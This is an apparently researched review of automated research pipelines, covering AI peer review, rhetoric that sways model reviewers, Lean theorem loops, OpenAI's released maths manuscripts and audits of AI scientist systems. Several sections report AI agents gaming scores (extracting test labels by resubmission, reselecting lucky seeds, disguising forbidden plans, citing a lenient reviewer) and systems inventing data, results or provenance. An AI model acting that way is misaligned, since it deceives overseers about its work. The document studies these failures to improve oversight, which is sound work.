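Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better papers had more human involvement. Authors reported at least 95% AI contribution at every stage for 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers, which works out to an acceptance rate of 12% for these papers (about seven of 59) and about 21% for the rest. The difference is suggestive, but it depends on a handful of papers and on what authors chose to report. When the threshold is lowered to at least 50% AI contribution at every stage, the shares are nearly the same (56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers).

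### Model scores and human decisions

At Agents4Science, only papers that models had rated highly got an expert score, and each got just one. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, covering all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. A detector had classified 21% of those reviews as AI-generated.

For the 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews, averaged human scores predicted the conference's decision better than averaged AI scores, with an AUC of 0.82 compared with 0.71. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5. Part of the gap may be due to the number of reviews, since human reviews were more common overall and an average over more reviews is less noisy. The decision is also a human judgement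 and doesn't prove a paper's quality.

The team also generated new reviews for 60 of the papers with agents based on GPT-5.1 and Claude. The GPT agents gave an average score of 7.3 and the Claude agents 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. The models' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores, so most of what the models agreed on was not what people were scoring.

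This limits what a pipeline can gain by adding reviewers. Suppose each model's score has correlation r with the human score, and any two models' scores have correlation ρ. The average of k models then has a correlation with the human score of

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

When each model's scores correlate with human scores at r = 0.15 and with other models' scores at ρ = 0.49, the average of three models' scores correlates with human scores at 0.18. Adding more models can't raise this above 0.15 / √0.49, or about 0.21. Human scores are also noisy, which lowers any correlation with them, and adding models doesn't remove that noise.

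Model reviews were also more alike in what they discussed than human reviews were. Two reviews of the same paper had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 if models wrote them and 0.81 if people did. A second model review is therefore less likely than a second human review to mention a fault that the first one missed.

### How much wording matters

Rewording a paper should change its review score only if it changes the paper's clarity. Baumann and colleagues found that model reviewers scored papers 0.45 points higher on average after a language model had reworded them. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which aspects of presentation affect scores. They compared versions of 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, and five models reviewed each version. The table gives the average change in overall score from the original, in points.

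| Aspect | More of it | Less of it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertive claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complex vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

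The reviewers' scores depended on how strongly a paper stated its case, while fancy prose had little effect. For novelty and breadth, cautious wording lowered scores more than bold wording raised them. A pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring draft will therefore tend to discard the more careful one, even if both report the same numbers. This is consistent with AgentRxiv and Jr. AI Scientist, where researchers suspected or observed that scoring favoured inflated drafts.

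The effects varied a lot between reviewers, and some rewrites meant to strengthen a paper lowered its score. Stricter instructions lowered scores by an average of 1.36 points but didn't consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to wording.

The sizes of these effects call for some caution, for two reasons. The rewrites could also alter captions, tables and the presentation of numbers, and software checked only structural features such as citations and code, so some changes may have gone beyond wording. Li and colleagues also found that low original scores tended to rise and high ones tended to fall, which would happen with any noisy reviewer who scored the same paper twice. Comparing bolder and more cautious versions of a paper is safer because both start from the same original.

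### How quick reviewing could sustain itself

If reviewers reward presentation, authors have a reason to work on it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, argue that this pattern can reinforce itself. In their mathematical model, each author does either exploratory research or research that takes less effort and is aimed at acceptance. Each reviewer either checks a paper carefully or relies on quick signals of merit, such as polish and a standard layout. A person or a machine can take any of these four roles.

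In their example, an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. Exploratory research costs 0.2 and acceptance-oriented research 0.1. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-oriented ones, and quick reviewers do the reverse. If a share y of reviews is quick, the authors' average payoffs are

acceptance-oriented: 0.45 + 0.2y − 0.1 = 0.35 + 0.2y

exploratory: 0.65 − 0.2y − 0.2 = 0.45 − 0.2y

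The two are equal when y = 0.25. Above that, acceptance-oriented research benefits authors more, so they start to switch while most reviewing is still careful. Their extra papers increase reviewers' workload, which makes quick reviewing more attractive. In the example, reviewers prefer it once more than half of authors are acceptance-oriented.

The community then tends towards one of two stable states. Either everyone explores and reviews carefully, or everyone aims for acceptance and reviews quickly. The acceptance rate is 65% in both states, so publication counts don't distinguish them. If an acceptance-oriented paper has 0.6 times the scientific value of an exploratory one, the value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39.

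Small reforms may not get a community out of the bad state. Suppose an outside body guarantees careful review for some papers while everyone else reviews quickly. Authors return to exploration only if the body covers more than 75% of papers. Temporary support can work only if it lasts until enough people have switched for the careful state to sustain itself.

The logic is sound, but the numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured them. If acceptance-oriented papers were worth 1.2 instead of 0.6, the "bad" state would produce more value than the good one. The result also depends on quick reviewers favouring different papers from careful reviewers. The wording experiments make this plausible, though they compared presentations of the same work rather than two kinds of research.

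*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. It compared papers whose reviewers were allowed to get help from language models with papers whose reviewers were not, and the effects of the policy were small or near zero. But many reviewers seem to have ignored the ban. A detector classified only 52.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37.0% without it. Since the policy changed the classification of only about 15% of reviews, an effect of 0.3 points on each of those would shift the average by less than 0.05. The experiment is evidence against a large effect of allowing such help, but it didn't test models that replace reviewers altogether.

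If a pipeline's only judge is a model reviewer, its papers may get no careful review. In Liu and colleagues' example, y is then 1, and acceptance-oriented work earns 0.55 while exploratory work earns 0.25. The pipeline can also produce another draft within hours.

### How many accepted papers are sound

Suppose that 10% of a pipeline's papers are sound, and that a reviewer judges 66% of sound papers and 66% of unsound papers correctly. Both figures are assumptions. Out of 1,000 papers, the reviewer accepts 66 of the 100 sound ones. It also accepts 34% of the 900 unsound ones, which is 306. The share of accepted papers that are sound is

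66 / (66 + 306) = 17.7%

The gate raises the share of sound papers from 10% to about 18%, but a corpus that stores every paper the gate accepts would still gain more than four unsound papers for every sound one.

A reviewer who is right two-thirds of the time sounds better than this because we tend to forget how many papers are unsound. If half of the reviewed papers were sound, 66% of the accepted ones would be. The table shows how this percentage depends on the reviewer's accuracy and the share of reviewed papers that are sound.

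| Reviewer is right on | 10% sound before review | 30% sound before review | 50% sound before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53.7% of papers | 11% | 33% | 54% |
| 66% | 18% | 45% | 66% |
| 81.5% | 33% | 65% | 82% |
| 90% | 50% | 79% | 90% |

The first and third rows use results from an audit by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, which Liu and colleagues describe. An auditor looking for hidden faults in automated research was right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the records of the work. The rows apply these rates equally to sound and unsound papers, which is a simplification. Even so, the comparison suggests that showing a reviewer the code and logs may help more than anything it can learn from the text. Liu and colleagues also note that fabricated papers have passed model review in tests.

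The kind of error a judge makes matters as much as its overall accuracy. The Automated Reviewer and the human committees both had a balanced accuracy of 66%, but the committees were much stricter. If we treat the human decisions in that earlier comparison as a measure of soundness, 15% of the papers accepted by the Automated Reviewer would be sound, compared with 24% of those accepted by the committees. The stricter judge is better for a corpus that feeds later papers, because a pipeline can easily replace a sound paper that was wrongly rejected.

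A pipeline could also require several reviewers to accept a paper. If their errors are independent, the share of accepted papers that are sound is 30% with two reviewers and 45% with three, though requiring three acceptances would reject 71% of the sound papers. If all the reviewers make the same mistakes, the share stays at 18%. Model reviewers are likely to fall in between, given how strongly their scores correlate.

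Repeated attempts have the opposite effect. Suppose the pipeline makes superficial revisions to a rejected paper and resubmits it, for up to five attempts, and the reviewer's errors are independent each time. An unsound paper is eventually accepted with probability 1 − 0.66⁵, or 87%, and a sound one almost always is. Only 11% of the accepted papers are sound, barely more than without review. Real reviewers are more consistent than this, and in the shadow evaluation the subagent kept rejecting the drafts however often the agents revised them. But both agents also sent early drafts to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a more lenient outside reviewer. It recommended acceptance, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

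## Loops in which a proof checker or a measurement decides

Some pipelines base the decision on a proof checker or a program that measures a result, rather than on a model reviewer. This almost eliminates certain errors, but other errors remain and can be easier to overlook because the result has passed a strict check.

### A library of proved theorems

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof, both written in code, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms or theorems it has already accepted. For example, a model can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing the numbers as 2a and 2b and showing that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). If the model writes 2ab instead of 2(a + b), Lean rejects the step, even if the explanation around it is convincing.

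Kasaura, Onda and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean*, built a feedback loop around this check. In their Conjecturing-Proving Loop, a person puts a few definitions into a library, and the pipeline then repeats three steps:

1. A language model reads the library and writes new conjectures in Lean, under an instruction that they need not be true. Lean discards any that follow directly from a theorem in the library or in Mathlib, Lean's standard library.
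2. The model tries to prove each remaining conjecture. It has up to 16 attempts and sees Lean's error message after each failure.
3. The pipeline adds the proved conjectures to the library with their proofs, and the model sees them in later rounds.

False conjectures use some computation but never enter the library. In the earlier calculation, a paper that depended on nine unchecked findings had a 2% chance that all nine were true, whereas nine findings from this library would all be true, barring a bug in Lean.

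The test used three classes of sets from topology, which the researchers renamed P1, P2 and P3 so that the model, OpenAI's o3, wouldn't recognise them. They checked whether its output included a theorem they hadn't shown it, that the intersection of two α-open sets is also α-open. This theorem was published in 1965. For comparison, they ran a simpler loop in which the model wrote each statement and its proof together.

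| | Conjecture first, then proof | Statement and proof together |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems per run, on average | 106 | 328 |
| Runs that found the target theorem | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The simpler loop proves more theorems, but easier ones. Suppose the model proposes an easy theorem and a hard one equally often, and a single attempt proves the easy one 50% of the time and the hard one 5% of the time (invented figures). If each statement gets one attempt, the library gains ten easy theorems for every hard one. With N attempts, a theorem that one attempt proves with probability r gets in with probability

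1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

For N = 16, that is almost 100% for the easy theorem and 56% for the hard one, so the library gains fewer than two easy theorems for each hard one.

Five runs against none is fairly good evidence but not overwhelming. Kasaura and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.024, and the two-sided value is 0.047.

### Whether the returned proofs helped

Kasaura and colleagues had the model re-prove all 2,123 theorems from the loop. It proved 99% of them with the library as it was when each theorem first appeared, and 91% with only the definitions. This comparison somewhat favours the library, because the set includes only theorems the model had already proved with the library in the prompt.

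The contrast was clearer for the target theorem, which the model proved in 7 of 80 attempts with the five libraries that had previously led to a proof, and in none of 80 without a library. If the success rate without a library were also 7 in 80, the chance of 80 failures in a row would be less than 1 in 1,000. But these were again libraries that had already worked, so an average library might help less. The proof that Kasaura and colleagues print uses none of the library's other theorems, which suggests that the library served as worked examples.

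The best test would be to run the whole loop without returning any proofs. Neither design found the target with only the definitions in the prompt, but each was stopped after 3 million tokens. The full loop used about 280 million tokens to find the theorem five times. At that rate, we would expect only 0.05 discoveries in 3 million tokens even with the library, so we can conclude very little from the failure.

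Returned proofs may also help newer models less. The team kept o3 partly because GPT-5 was too good at these theorems from the start.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Lean doesn't establish that a theorem is new. The loop checks novelty only against Mathlib and its own library, which is why a theorem from 1965 could pass.

Lean also does not establish that a theorem is interesting. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) describes a "triviality trap" in which a model can easily produce valid statements that no mathematician would care about. Liz Lemma's steering threshold, which only moves two terms across an inequality sign, would pass Lean's check.

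The third gap is between the formal statement and the prose. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 when working with them. It will therefore accept a proof that a − b is never negative, and a paper could present this as a fact about ordinary subtraction. *Graffiti3Loop* (2026) describes a partial safeguard for machine-made conjectures about graphs (networks of points and lines). The system translates each conjecture into Lean and checks that a submitted proof proves that exact statement, since a proof of something else could also compile. This check compares only formal texts, so somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the prose.

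In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, can develop a singularity in finite time (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). The proof came with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have produced two different proofs. If both are right, the theorem holds, but Lean checked a different proof from the one in the paper.

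### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and an average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt (*OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*).

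OpenAI said the manuscripts included solutions to, or significant progress on, hundreds of open problems, but warned that the results were at different stages of verification and that those without a Lean proof might contain errors. The headline of ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) left out both qualifications and counted families of problems as individual problems. OpenAI's "hundreds" was still a strong claim, since most of the main results had no machine-checked proof. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious than the company's statement and announced "a new era of discovery".

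Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. This is a small, real example of the inherited errors estimated in the earlier calculation. Lean catches mistakes like a missing minus sign if somebody writes the argument in Lean.

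OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify hypotheses, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI's internal audit found the errors, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

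The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the release. The real share with errors is probably higher, because experts can't have read most of the manuscripts closely in that time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his area, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae, or about 156 of 372 if each family has one main result. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* had given the same percentage after the withdrawals, so the share seems to have barely changed, even though OpenAI had promised more formal proofs.

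These Lean proofs are the strongest confirmation so far, provided the formal statements match the manuscripts. The evidence for the rest is mostly expert opinion. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. The best-known claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science, had no independent confirmation at release, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

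Experts also disagree about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before. After OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results reused ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

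Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI has published how many problems it tried, which is more than most research papers report, but a list of the failures would show which kinds of problems the model can't solve.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI added a note to each withdrawn manuscript and keeps earlier versions public when it makes corrections. This preserves the historical record, but a pipeline that searches public papers by similarity could easily retrieve an old version with the faulty proof.

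### Nine agents and one score

Most machine-learning research has no equivalent of a proof, but its results can often be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Anthropic's Jiaxin Wen, Liang Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the same open problem of how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves.

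The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (trained model − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the strong model trained on correct labels gets 80%, and the strong model trained on the weak teacher's labels gets 75%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/20, or 0.75.

The agents proposed and ran their own experiments and shared findings and code. They had no access to the correct labels, so they submitted predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR. On a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot replies, two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The difference doesn't measure research ability alone, because the agents could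 also invent new methods and submit as often as they liked.

The agents also found four ways to game the score:

- **Shortcuts in the data.** In the mathematics dataset, the most common answer to a problem was often the right one, so an agent could skip the weak teacher altogether.
- **Lucky seeds.** An agent trained the same method with many random starts, kept the best-scoring model and used it to train the next one.
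- **Extracting labels.** An agent changed one prediction and resubmitted. If the score rose, the new label was right. The agents did this for the five test examples they were least sure of.
- **Running the code.** In the coding dataset, agents tested the programs directly instead of learning to judge them from weak labels.

Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these, and patching them only led to new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours.

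They therefore applied two methods from the chat dataset to mathematics and coding, changing the settings but not the methods. The best method worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. A similar method, which had scored 0.78, gained only 0.5 points when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, a gain within the noise.

The original test set already included data from different sources or harder problems. But on mathematics and coding, methods that exploited shortcuts also did well on the harder problems, because those problems had the same shortcuts. A held-out test is useful only if it doesn't contain the shortcuts that a method exploits.

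### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), built more of these precautions into the loop. In it, agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models.

For each one, four agents first wrote a survey of the literature. Then five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and earlier results, chose a method, and wrote a short paper on it before testing it. Model monitors checked that the code matched the paper and used neither test data nor a stronger model's output. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The system posted the paper, unchanged, to a forum with the code and score, where the other agents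 could build on them.

This feedback loop is like AgentRxiv, except that a separate program supplies the result, so an agent can't put an invented score in the paper. It can still misunderstand why a method worked.

The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closes, combined across benchmarks by a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, closing 80% and 20% gives √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%, while closing 100% and 0% gives nothing. An agent therefore can't succeed by perfecting one benchmark and neglecting the others. The best scores varied widely, as Chen and colleagues report:

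| Failure | Gap closed by the best method | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | A different incentive to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
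| Privacy violation | 57% | Questions about European data-protection law |
| Power seeking | 41% | Games not used for scoring |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's wrong belief) | 26% | Longer conversations with false premises |

The method with the best score beat the untrained model on all ten held-out tests, which the agents never saw, and the improvement carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised one benchmark instead of several, the result didn't generalise.

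A sycophancy experiment gives weak evidence that sharing findings through the forum helps. Removing the forum lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1%, but each setup was run only once, and the reference run for a different test scored 29.4%. The two reference runs therefore differed by about as much as the runs with and without the forum.

### Why a held-out test is needed

Agents can over-fit a score without cheating, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck, as with AgentRxiv's 40 methods on MATH-500. If agents try 150 methods that all close 40% of the gap, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best one will appear to close about 48% on average. If we score the winner on new questions, its expected score falls back to 40% because the error is new.

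This stops working once somebody uses the new questions to choose again. If we took the ten leading methods and kept the one with the best held-out score, luck would add about 4.6 points to that score. Chen and colleagues chose the methods for their final tests in a similar way, so they treated the held-out benchmark as part of that selection. For an independent check they used Petri, an audit in which a language model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length.

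Petri is limited because Claude Sonnet 4.6 both runs the conversations and judges them. Language models also grade some of the benchmarks, so the measurement, though separate from the agents, sometimes depends on a model's judgement.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in AI safety research and a paper on one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team implemented and scored. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

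Anthropic's team doesn't treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted ideas and never saw the scores, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas per failure, so luck inflates it more. A fairer test would give people the same server, budget and number of attempts. The results support the narrower claim that agents can search through many methods cheaply once people have built a good measure.

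The team also compared 30 runs started from the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. In the weak-to-strong study, however, giving each agent a different broad direction helped considerably. Without this, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having a model train on its own answers. The August agents also converged, with 98% of their sycophancy methods using one training approach, but they kept improving. Perhaps variety matters less when the literature already contains an approach that works.

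### What still got past the checks

A monitor that read the records after each run flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance; one agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three, and none became a reported method. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor could have missed some cheating.

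The check for side effects was weaker. It rejected a method only if performance on general mathematics, knowledge or instruction-following clearly fell. With 200 to 300 questions per test, that meant a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell in all ten reported runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check allowed every drop. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of ten falls in ten runs would be about one in a thousand. The runs share questions and some models, so the true odds are less extreme, but the pattern suggests a real decline that the individual checks missed.

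In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version. This time the agent was optimising the Petri score, so the 65% may partly reflect over-fitting. A new audit not used in the selection would give a better estimate.

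## Oversight of the pipeline and of what it publishes

A separate scoring program can check only claims that somebody can turn into a score. For papers with other kinds of claims, oversight has to come from records made during the run, rules about which papers may enter the corpus, and the policies of the conferences, journals and archives that publish the papers. The human time each check takes matters a great deal, because a pipeline can write papers much faster than people can read them.

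### Linking each number to its code

A provenance record shows which source, code run or data each claim in a paper came from. *Autonomous LLM-Driven Research* (Ifargan, Hafner, Kishony and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, an early pipeline that produces such records. The pipeline starts with a dataset and takes language models through 17 steps, from exploring the data to writing the paper. Each step receives only selected outputs from earlier steps, which lets software trace where the model got a number.

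In the finished paper, every number from the analysis is a link. Suppose the spam-filter paper reports that the error rate fell by 0.2 points. The link leads to a note with the formula, 4.3 − 4.1. From there the reader can go to the table with both figures, then to the output file behind the table, and then to the code that produced the file. Software creates and verifies the links, so the writing model can't make one up.

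These links should expose an invented number, and they make it easier to notice a real number under the wrong heading. They don't show whether the code tested the right thing. When Ifargan and colleagues checked ten papers on two simple datasets, the tables in all ten correctly represented the analysis, yet two papers had major errors. One misinterpreted a sound analysis, and the other was based on a faulty one. Those papers predate the links, but links would have led from every number in them to a real calculation. Ifargan and colleagues don't report testing whether the links help readers find errors.

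It does have evidence that human comments help. One task was to repeat a published study that compared ways of predicting how deep to insert a child's breathing tube. Nine of ten papers were wrong with the study's original, broad goal, but all three were right when people added a few brief comments per run. If the comments made no difference, the chance of this result would be about 1.4%. People typically commented while the model was writing the code, when it could still change the analysis.

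### Contracts for the experiments

Many claims in a paper are non-numerical, such as those about what earlier work found, what method the code uses, or why the method succeeded. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes XCIENTIST, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that keeps records for these claims too.

Its first component is an evidence graph, a database of methods, datasets and comparisons from about 50,000 computer-science papers. Where possible, each entry includes a quotation from the source and the conditions under which the finding held. The system uses the graph both to propose an idea and to plan the experiment. It is therefore more likely to account for a source's caveats in the experiment than if the model had seen only a short summary.

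The second component is a set of validation contracts, one for each stage. Each contract specifies the inputs, which files the agent may change, what it must produce and how to tell whether it has finished. A worker agent does the job, and a separate validator inspects the resulting files. A written progress report doesn't count as a result. If something is missing, the worker has to repair it.

For an idea with four components, the code must allow each one to be switched off, and the contract requires four ablations. If an ablation is missing, the study can't be marked fully validated. This requirement addresses a known weakness, since Jr. AI Scientist tended to invent ablation results.

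In one case study, the task was to add a correction to an existing traffic-forecasting model, but the first version replaced the model altogether and did worse. Later versions restored the original model and changed only the correction. Without a record of which code had run, a paper could have attributed the first version's result to the wrong method.

### How Wang and colleagues measure claim drift

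Wang and colleagues call an unresolved mismatch between a claim and its evidence "claim drift". They check three relations:

- whether the cited source supports the idea,
- whether the code that ran is the method in the paper,
- whether the experiments support the conclusion.

A method can change during a study without any drift, as long as the description and the conclusion change with it.

For each relation, they count the claims with a confirmed mismatch (D), the claims they can't verify from the records (U) and all the claims to which the relation applies (N). The audit claim drift rate is

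(D + U) / N

One study, on memory for language-model agents, made 43 claims about earlier work. One claim didn't match its source and four couldn't be verified, which together make up 11.6% of the claims.

XCIENTIST's rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% across three research tasks and three relations. In all nine comparisons, its rate was lower than those of EvoScientist, InternAgent-1.5 and version 2 of The AI Scientist. The other systems' rates ranged from 10% to 100%.

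The measure's name is misleading, because a missing record counts the same as a false claim. The table separates the two by summing the published counts over all tasks and relations. A claim that needs two relations counts twice.

| System | Claims checked | Confirmed mismatch | Unverifiable | Confirmed mismatch after a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 0.8% | 7.2% | 1.1% |
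| EvoScientist | 111 | 0.9% | 50.5% | 8.1% |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 5.4% | 58.6% | 14.4% |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 122 | 5.7% | 41.8% | 18.9% |

In the first audit, XCIENTIST and EvoScientist had almost the same share of confirmed mismatches. Most of XCIENTIST's advantage came from having fewer claims that nobody could verify.

The last column adds the results of a second audit, in which GPT-6 Astra searched more widely for evidence on the 198 unverifiable claims. It found that 34 of the 172 claims from the other three systems were mismatches, compared with one of the 26 from XCIENTIST. Poor records had therefore hidden some false claims, but most of the 172 (113) had support.

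There are several reasons not to read the table as a ranking of honesty. Wang and colleagues designed both XCIENTIST and the measure, which gives higher scores to systems that keep the kind of records XCIENTIST keeps. The audit found about three times as many claims for XCIENTIST as for any other system. If many of these were minor and easy to document, they would lower the rate without making the important claims more reliable. When people reviewed 20 of the labels, they changed six, all to "supported", partly because they found evidence the automatic audit had missed. Wang and colleagues also didn't run XCIENTIST without the graph or without the contracts, so we don't know how much either contributed.

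A provenance record can be false if an agent writes it. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, Kimi had to turn an incomplete laboratory notebook into a procedure for making copper nanoparticles. It filled the gaps with details such as a centrifuge speed of 4,000 revolutions per minute and attributed them to a "literature correlation" step. Someone checking only that every detail had a source would have accepted these details. Records are safer when software writes them as the code runs, as in data-to-paper, or when the agent commits its plans before the experiments, as in Fujimura's system.

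### What an auditor can find in the logs

Records help only if somebody reads them. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests how much records help by auditing Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist on an invented task in which a program has to classify strings of coloured shapes.

Luo and colleagues first looked for faults. In one test, they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth. The code showed that the system had often used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, and its papers didn't always disclose this.

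In another test, each system had to pick the best of five candidate methods. Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores, so that the method with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist picked this method in 49% of trials, compared with none when the test scores were not reversed. Agent Laboratory picked it in 10%, compared with 1%. Choosing a method by its test score inflates the reported results.

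They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check for four kinds of fault. For each kind, they tested it on 200 projects, half of which had the fault. They gave it either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Fault | Correct, paper alone | Correct, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data into the training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
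| Misusing measures of success | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best of several test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the paper alone was almost no help. Liu and colleagues quote somewhat different figures for this audit, possibly from another version.

The improvement may be smaller in practice. Leaked test data and misused measures were rare or absent in the systems' own projects, so Luo and colleagues inserted these faults by hand and, for leaked data, edited the logs to match. Accuracy rose by 34.5 and 24.5 points on these two faults, but by only 15 and 16.5 points on the other two. The auditor was a language model, so the figures don't measure how well people would do with the same records.

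Suppose such an auditor screens 1,000 papers, 200 of which have one of these faults, and rejects every paper it flags. With the paper alone, the auditor detected 47% of the faults and wrongly flagged 44.3% of the sound projects. At those rates, about 552 papers would remain, and 19% of them would have the fault, barely below the original 20%. With the logs and code, it detected 78.3% and wrongly flagged 30%, so about 603 papers would remain and 7% of them would have the fault.

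The second auditor also rejects 240 sound papers. To avoid that, a person could check each of the 397 flagged papers before rejecting it, but at an hour each this would take about ten weeks.

### Rules for admitting papers to the corpus

The evidence for admission rules is thinner. Some are only proposals, and for others we have to rely on experiments that tested something similar.

| Rule | Evidence so far | Human time |
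|---|---|---|
| Label papers by origin | Proposal | Almost none |
| Cap the number of self-authored documents | Simulations without a cap suggest where to set it | None |
| Quarantine papers until somebody replicates them | Proposal | Little, if software runs the replication |
| Require human approval | Partly tested, through comments during a run | Minutes to hours per paper |
| Withdraw papers that depend on a faulty one | One case at OpenAI, no controlled test | Little if the records are good, otherwise a lot |

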